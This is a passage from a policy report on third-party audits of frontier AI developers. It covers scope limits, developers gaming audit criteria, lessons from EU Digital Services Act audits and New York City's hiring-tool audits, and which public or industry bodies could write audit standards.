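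Brundage and colleagues want the report to give a reason for each exclusion, such as lack of resources, irrelevance or denial of access. If the auditor ran out of time, the next audit can fill the gap, but if the developer refused access to a server, readers should know that before they rely on the findings about the other servers.

One missing record in a sample counts as a failure, but losing a whole month's log limits the audit's scope. Under IAASB rules, an auditor who cannot get enough evidence must qualify the conclusion, decline to give one, or withdraw where the law permits. In a qualified conclusion, the auditor might state that the developer met the access criterion "except for May, when no log was available". If the missing evidence could undermine the whole result, the auditor should decline to give a conclusion. If the client proposes restrictions at the start that would clearly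 force the auditor to do so, the auditor must normally refuse the engagement.

The public summary also has to report the gaps. Brundage and colleagues suggest having the auditor attest that the company's summary is fair. The auditor could refuse to attest to any summary that reports the criteria met but omits the ones not tested.

### Gaming, and the freedom to add tests

Once a developer knows the criteria, it can improve its score without improving its safety. This is a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that people who must meet a target tend to optimise for the target instead of the goal behind it. Each of the three examples is open to it:

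- Two managers could approve every request for the weights within three seconds, without reading any.
- A team could give a new model to 25 employees at a time, since the limit applies only above 25.
- The developer could train its chatbot to add "you could also talk to a friend" to every long conversation, whatever else it had written.

The auditor can address this by withholding the test material, such as the 600 conversations, the dates of the attempted theft, and the records in the sample, while still publishing the criteria, which users need to see. Brundage and colleagues want companies to commit not to view, keep or train on test material without the auditor's consent. They also suggest adding "canary" data, such as a unique string of characters, to the tests. If a later model can reproduce the string, its training data probably included the tests.

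Measuring the same thing a second way also makes a test harder to game. The auditor could check how long managers spent on each approval, or ask ten of them to explain a request they approved last month. For internal deployment, the auditor could count everyone who used a model over its lifetime.

Some problems will not appear in any list of criteria. Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors need the freedom to choose their methods and adjust the scope as they learn more. Otherwise, in their view, a company can meet its commitments in form while serious risks go unexamined. They also consider it essential to make loosely structured attempts to break a system, in order to find new kinds of failure. An auditor who notices an unlisted server while checking the access log should be able to examine it that week.

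One objection to this freedom is that an auditor who keeps adding tests will eventually find something wrong at any company. Results also become harder to compare, and a developer that met every agreed criterion could reasonably complain about a surprise one. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, warning that overly flexible standards let companies shop for a favourable auditor and let auditors cut corners.

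The auditor can keep most of the benefit by running the same core tests at every developer and reserving some time for added tests, such as the 15 days for surprises in the 200-day plan. The report should list added tests separately and explain what prompted each one. A clean result from an added test should not offset a failure on an agreed criterion. If an added test reveals a serious, verified failure, such as an unprotected copy of the weights, the auditor should report it prominently, even though no agreed criterion covered it. The contract should let the developer object to an added test on legal or safety grounds, with unresolved disputes going to an arbitrator, but not veto a test because it was not on the original list.

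## What happened when audits began without agreed criteria, and who could write them

Two existing laws show what can happen when auditors must start before anyone has agreed on detailed criteria. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires yearly independent audits of the largest online platforms and search engines. New York City requires employers to have certain hiring software audited for bias.

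### How platforms came to define their own duties

The DSA's audit duty covers services that have at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated. Each company hires its own auditor, whose opinion on each obligation is positive, positive with comments, or negative. The company then publishes the audit report.

Some duties in the EU's Digital Services Act are fairly specific, but others depend on words such as "promptly" and "frequently". The broadest duties, in Articles 34 and 35, require a platform to assess and reduce "systemic risks", including risks to fundamental rights and public health. A separate EU regulation on how to conduct the audits leaves auditors to set the criteria, partly from benchmarks that the platform supplies.

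Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, describes how EY, one of the four largest accounting firms, set the criteria for its audit of Facebook. EY copied the text of the law as its criterion and added "management's definition" where Facebook had interpreted a term. Its contract with Meta, Facebook's owner, barred EY from giving opinions on legal interpretation, and EY said in its assurance report that Meta was responsible for defining ambiguous terms.

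Facebook defined "timely" handling of complaints as handling them within 72 hours. It defined "frequently" posting illegal content as seven violations in a year, after which it would block the user for 24 hours. An auditor can test compliance with both definitions precisely, but the result shows only whether Facebook followed its own rules. Holznagel found no case in which EY called a definition inadequate.

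This approach can miss real problems. The DSA requires large platforms to let users choose recommendations that are not based on profiling. Campaign groups objected that Facebook and Instagram did not keep this choice switched on. EY did not report a problem, and it had no criterion for whether the choice had to last.

The firm had some reason to be cautious, since only courts can settle what a law means and auditors might interpret it differently. Holznagel accepts that audits would become more subjective but thinks competing interpretations would help people reach a consensus. That seems right if each auditor publishes its interpretation. FTI Consulting, which audited X, did this for one duty by applying named readability tests to X's terms and conditions.

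### The spread of opinions

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the first two rounds of DSA audits. KPMG sells these audits and audited TikTok in the first round, so it has an interest in showing that they work.

| | 2024 round | 2025 round |
|---|---|---|
| Services with published audits | 19 | 23 |
| Negative overall opinions | 16 or 18, depending on the count | 19 |
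| Single obligations: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Single obligations: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Single obligations: negative | 11% | 6% |

The lower count for 2024 comes from KPMG's figure of 84 percent. Compact's *From regulation to reality* counts 18 negative reports. Its count includes reports with "qualified" opinions, which may explain the difference. In 2025, Stripchat received a positive overall opinion and Snapchat received a positive one with comments, while the auditors of Facebook and Instagram gave no overall opinion.

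The overall opinions make the platforms look much worse than the opinions on single obligations. If an audit covers 50 obligations and each has an independent 6 percent chance of a negative opinion, the chance of at least one negative opinion is about 95 percent. Similarly, if a frontier audit reported only an overall "fail," readers could not tell whether the developer had filed a report late or left its model weights unprotected.

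KPMG describes the change between the rounds as steady improvement. But the three percentages for individual obligations add up to 100, so they leave out obligations on which the auditor reached no conclusion. If an auditor reaches no conclusion where it would otherwise have given a negative one, the negative share falls even though the platform has not changed.

Auditors also disagreed about how to reach an overall opinion. According to KPMG, X received no negative opinion on any individual obligation in 2025, but its auditor gave a negative overall opinion because of the number of Commission investigations. The auditors of Facebook and Instagram responded to the same problem by giving no overall opinion.

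Specific duties appear to have produced more negative findings than vague ones. In 2025, 43 percent of reports gave a negative opinion on the duty to promptly tell people who report content what was decided and how to challenge the decision. The articles on systemic risk had one of the highest numbers of "positive with comments" opinions, which KPMG attributes partly to their broad and subjective wording. A developer that publishes specific commitments may therefore get a worse-looking audit than one that publishes vague ones.

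### Withheld opinions and a replaced auditor

EY gave no conclusion on Facebook's compliance with 14 provisions that the Commission was investigating, including the main ones on systemic risk. It argued that the investigations might produce important contrary evidence. The European Contact Group, an industry coalition of audit firms that includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO, had advised its members to withhold conclusions in many such cases. Holznagel finds no basis in the DSA for withholding them and notes that EY said Facebook had cooperated fully.

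Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, thinks the auditors feared legal or professional trouble if the Commission later contradicted them. EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 audits, so the trade association's advice affected most of the market and in effect became one of the most important rules for the audits.

FTI did not follow that advice. It gave X negative opinions on assessing and reducing systemic risks, even though the Commission was investigating X over the same duties. For example, X claimed to have assessed its data-related risks but did not produce the assessment. X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, arguing that the law was unclear and that the Commission might disagree with FTI. X then hired BDO, which withheld its conclusions on matters under investigation.

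Changing auditors is legal, and some EU audit rules require it to protect independence. The timing is suspicious but doesn't prove that X wanted a more lenient auditor. Either way, the public learned less from the second report than from the first about how X handled systemic risk.

Scott and Jahangir (2026) report in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that some companies had not published their reports for the 2026 round by 1 December. Most companies now compare their child-protection measures with guidelines that the Commission issued in July 2025, which give companies and auditors a shared reference point that the first round lacked. FTI rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for a second year and rejected Pornhub's argument that site-wide age checks would push people to less safe sites. Scott and Jahangir warn, however, that the reports still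 do not show whether users are safe.

### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144, by contrast, gives auditors an exact measure, but one that covers only a small part of the problem. Under the law, which the city has enforced since July 2023, an employer may use an automated tool to screen candidates only if an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results.

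The auditor calculates an "impact ratio", which is the selection rate for one group divided by the rate for the group with the highest rate. If a tool selects 30 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, the ratio for women is 0.30 ÷ 0.50, or 0.6. The auditor repeats this for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations of sex and race. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish 0.6 and comply, although other anti-discrimination laws would still apply. The required calculation does not cover age or disability, or test whether the tool identifies people who would do the job well.

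In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give to candidates. Employers largely decide for themselves whether their software falls under the law, so a missing report doesn't prove a violation. The employer may have no such tool, may have decided that its tool is exempt, or may be ignoring the law. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, a common rule of thumb in discrimination cases. Employers with worse results may have concluded that the law did not apply to them.

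The New York State Comptroller's review, *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), found that enforcement was weak too. The responsible city department had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The city therefore needed skilled inspectors as well as a precise metric.

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) concludes that the law appears to have been too narrow to meaningfully change employers' behaviour.

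### What carries over to frontier AI

The DSA audits confirm that the company under audit will probably define a vague duty itself if nobody else does. This supports the objection that a developer's own framework is not neutral enough to be the only source of audit criteria.

Auditors may also withhold opinions on frontier developers. The EU's AI Office has already asked OpenAI and Anthropic about security incidents involving their models. An auditor who extended the European Contact Group's approach to such requests could decline to give a conclusion on the incidents readers care about most. The audit contract should therefore require the auditor to describe the evidence and test results even when withholding a conclusion. A new auditor should also list its predecessor's unresolved findings and what happened to each, so that a developer cannot keep them out of later reports by changing firms.

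An audit may change nothing even when its findings are clear. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) reports that Bogen, a former responsible-AI lead at Meta, thinks outside testing alone won't make frontier models safe. FTI's findings did not lead X to adopt its recommendations, which supports her view.

Developers should find it harder to exempt themselves under the Illinois law than employers did in New York, because the Illinois law uses computing power and revenue to decide which developers it covers. Researchers also know who most of the large developers are, whereas they cannot list every employer that uses screening software. But a developer can still narrow its duties by deciding which internal uses of a model count as extensive. A single metric could also distort frontier audits. If auditors had to report only how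 often a model refused dangerous requests, a developer could score well while leaving its weights easy to steal.

Outsiders will be less able to check audits of frontier AI than audits of platforms. Anyone with a Facebook account could check whether the recommendation setting lasted, and campaign groups did. Outsiders cannot test an unreleased model, so a poor audit of it might go unnoticed for years. Frontier auditors therefore need to disclose more about their methods than the platforms' auditors did, and another auditor should repeat some of their tests.

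The DSA will soon apply to a frontier developer directly. Rijo (2026) reports in *Explaining VLOSE* that the Commission has designated ChatGPT, which has 159 million users in the EU, as a very large online search engine. The added duties apply by the end of December 2026, according to Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*. They include an annual audit, which could help develop criteria for harm to users. Google, for example, added people's unhealthy relationships with chatbots to the risks in its 2026 assessments. But the audit covers ChatGPT as a service to people in the EU, so it should not replace an audit of OpenAI's weights or internal models.

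### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create their own standards body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. In late September 2026, the companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. OpenAI had publicly confirmed on 15 September that it was working on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

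The planned AI body is modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokerage firms and is funded by the industry. FINRA answers to a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The AI body would also be funded by industry but would have no government oversight.

The companies first wanted federal involvement. In July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a body that would test models for up to 30 days before release. Participation would be voluntary at first and later required for releasing a model in the United States. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was considering a similar plan. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, says the effort stalled when a draft executive order failed to win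 enough support inside the administration. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had reportedly advised Trump against a standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*).

李 gives the most detailed account of the planned body's work in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese article based on The Information's report. The body would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, specify how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary commitments, and certify auditors. Its founders had not decided whether it should test models itself, how it would divide that work with the US Commerce Department's testing centre, or what its membership rules would be. Stan reports that its enforcement powers were also undefined.

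Such a body would probably have excellent technical knowledge. Its possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, although the companies had not yet approached everyone on their list. The body could also revise its criteria quickly, because three companies can agree on a change faster than a legislature can.

The main problem is that the companies would help write the criteria for their own audits and decide who may carry them out. An auditor that gave a founding company a bad report might fear losing its certification. The companies could also set standards that suit their own products. Meta and many developers of open models would probably not be in the first group assessed, but the standards could later apply to them. Some people in the industry fear that this would create a barrier for competitors, especially those that release open models.

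### Public overseers and licensed verifiers

The Council on Foreign Relations article *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* compares industry funding of AI evaluators with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond issuers paid for their own ratings. FINRA limits such conflicts of interest by having more public governors than industry representatives on its board, but public governors can develop conflicts too. The article's three authors, who include former AI officials from the National Security Agency and NIST, recommend paying for safety specifications entirely with money from outside the industry. AI companies could instead fund shared testing equipment.

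This division makes sense because developers' knowledge is very useful for building a test, but they have a conflict of interest when they choose the pass mark. It wouldn't remove all of the developers' influence, since the people writing the specifications would still need information from them and might hope to work for them later.

A public overseer could work like the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the US Congress created in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. The board registers and inspects the firms that audit listed companies, sets rules for their work, and can punish them. The SEC appoints its members and approves its rules. An equivalent body for AI could require auditors to explain why they withheld an opinion and could inspect a sample of their files each year.

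In the United States, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, not the PCAOB, writes the accounting rules that a company's financial statements must follow. An AI version of the PCAOB could therefore improve auditors' work and still leave them with no agreed limit on a safety filter's failure rate. Frontier AI would need a second body to write the criteria, or one body with both jobs.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes an independent body to accredit and fund evaluators. Its funding would address a problem raised in Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*: many assessors are so small that they depend financially on the companies they assess. If the clearinghouse assigned auditors, it would also be harder for a company to replace an auditor it disliked, as X may have done.

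Another proposal would have governments license private verification organisations to certify models against stated claims or requirements. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposes a related design in which governments set the required outcomes and licensed private regulators compete to find good ways of achieving them. Anthropic would be one of the regulators' customers, so Clark has a commercial interest in the design.

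Competition among verifiers could bring in technical experts and better methods, but developers might choose the most lenient verifier. A government could revoke the licence of a verifier whose clients caused too much harm. That works for frequent harms, such as bad advice to users, but doesn't work well for catastrophes. A careless verifier could approve dangerous models for years before anything went wrong.

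### Federal bills and formal standards bodies

Three major proposals for regulating frontier AI were before Congress as of 4 December 2026, and none had become law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so auditors would still have to find their criteria elsewhere. The MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release, which would force the regulator to decide what is safe enough. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, but most of its measures would start 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in January 2027, those measures would start in mid-2028, after the Illinois audit duty begins.

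A federal regulator would have the most legal force of the candidates and would not depend on developers' voluntary cooperation. But it would have to compete with developers for staff, and a change of government could weaken its standards. Some people working on the industry's own body already doubt that the Commerce Department's testing centre has enough resources. They have an interest in saying so, but the shortage is plausible because most people who can test frontier models work in the private sector.

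International and European standards bodies publish drafts for comment and seek agreement among many countries. Auditors can often presume that the resulting criteria are suitable. The criteria may also be more acceptable abroad, since the Council on Foreign Relations authors expect US allies to be reluctant to follow an American body funded by industry.

ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them compulsory. European standards can have more force, because once the EU formally recognises one under the AI Act, regulators presume that a provider following it meets the duties it covers. The main drawback of standards is that they are slow to change, because ISO reviews its own only every five years. Developers can also send their own experts to the committees, which brings in knowledge but reduces independence.

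The table gives a rough judgement of each candidate. Most of them do not exist yet, so their final design could change these ratings.

| Candidate | Independence from developers | Technical knowledge | Speed of revision | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Low | High | High | None unless a law or contract adopts its rules |
| Public overseer like the PCAOB | High if developers do not control its budget | Moderate | Moderate | High over auditors |
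| Licensed verification organisations | Low if developers choose and pay them | High | High | Depends on what a certificate allows |
| Federal regulator | High, though open to lobbying | Moderate | Low for laws, moderate for guidance | High |
| International and European standards bodies | Moderate | Moderate | Low | Low alone, higher when a law recognises the standard |

### A standing board instead of a fixed standard

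Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024), in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, argue that fixed audit standards for AI can do harm because they multiply, contradict each other and soon go out of date. They point out that ChatGPT changed its underlying model and gained image features in less than a year, so a standard written for the first version would have been completely insufficient for the later one. They propose a permanent board that keeps updating audit methods, covers how companies develop AI as well as the finished models, and involves the people AI may harm.

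In 2026, the Astra models solved AISI's hardest cyber range the first time AISI tested them on it, which supports the point about speed. A board could write a lasting criterion that defines the attacker and the required result, and list the approved tests in an annex that it revises every few months.

Constant revision also has drawbacks. Readers cannot compare two audits if the criteria changed between them, and a developer could lobby for a looser rule just before its audit. The board could reduce both problems by fixing one version for each audit period and requiring auditors to repeat some of the old tests alongside the new ones. Manheim and colleagues also warn of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the body that is supposed to oversee it. Lobbyists can keep trying to influence a permanent board, so its funding and membership rules matter as much as its technical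 skill.

The Center for Democracy and Technology lists eight factors that outside assessment needs to be effective. It warns that a badly designed system could overlook the most important causes of risk, neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. The last of these is the main danger for a standards body run by three developers. A completely independent board could still neglect emotional dependence on chatbots if it were staffed only by experts in weapons and cyberattacks.

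A final disagreement is whether to require audits before the criteria exist. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime* argues that the legal duty should come first, because regulators need it as a basis for minimum criteria. It also argues that developers should not be able to use confidentiality agreements to keep findings from regulators. Experience under the DSA gives this approach some support, since the Commission issued its guidelines on minors after the first audits and most companies now use those guidelines. But that depended on a public body willing to write them. Illinois has created the duty without assigning anyone to write criteria, so the definitions that developers and auditors agree on for the first audits in 2028 could become the standard by default.
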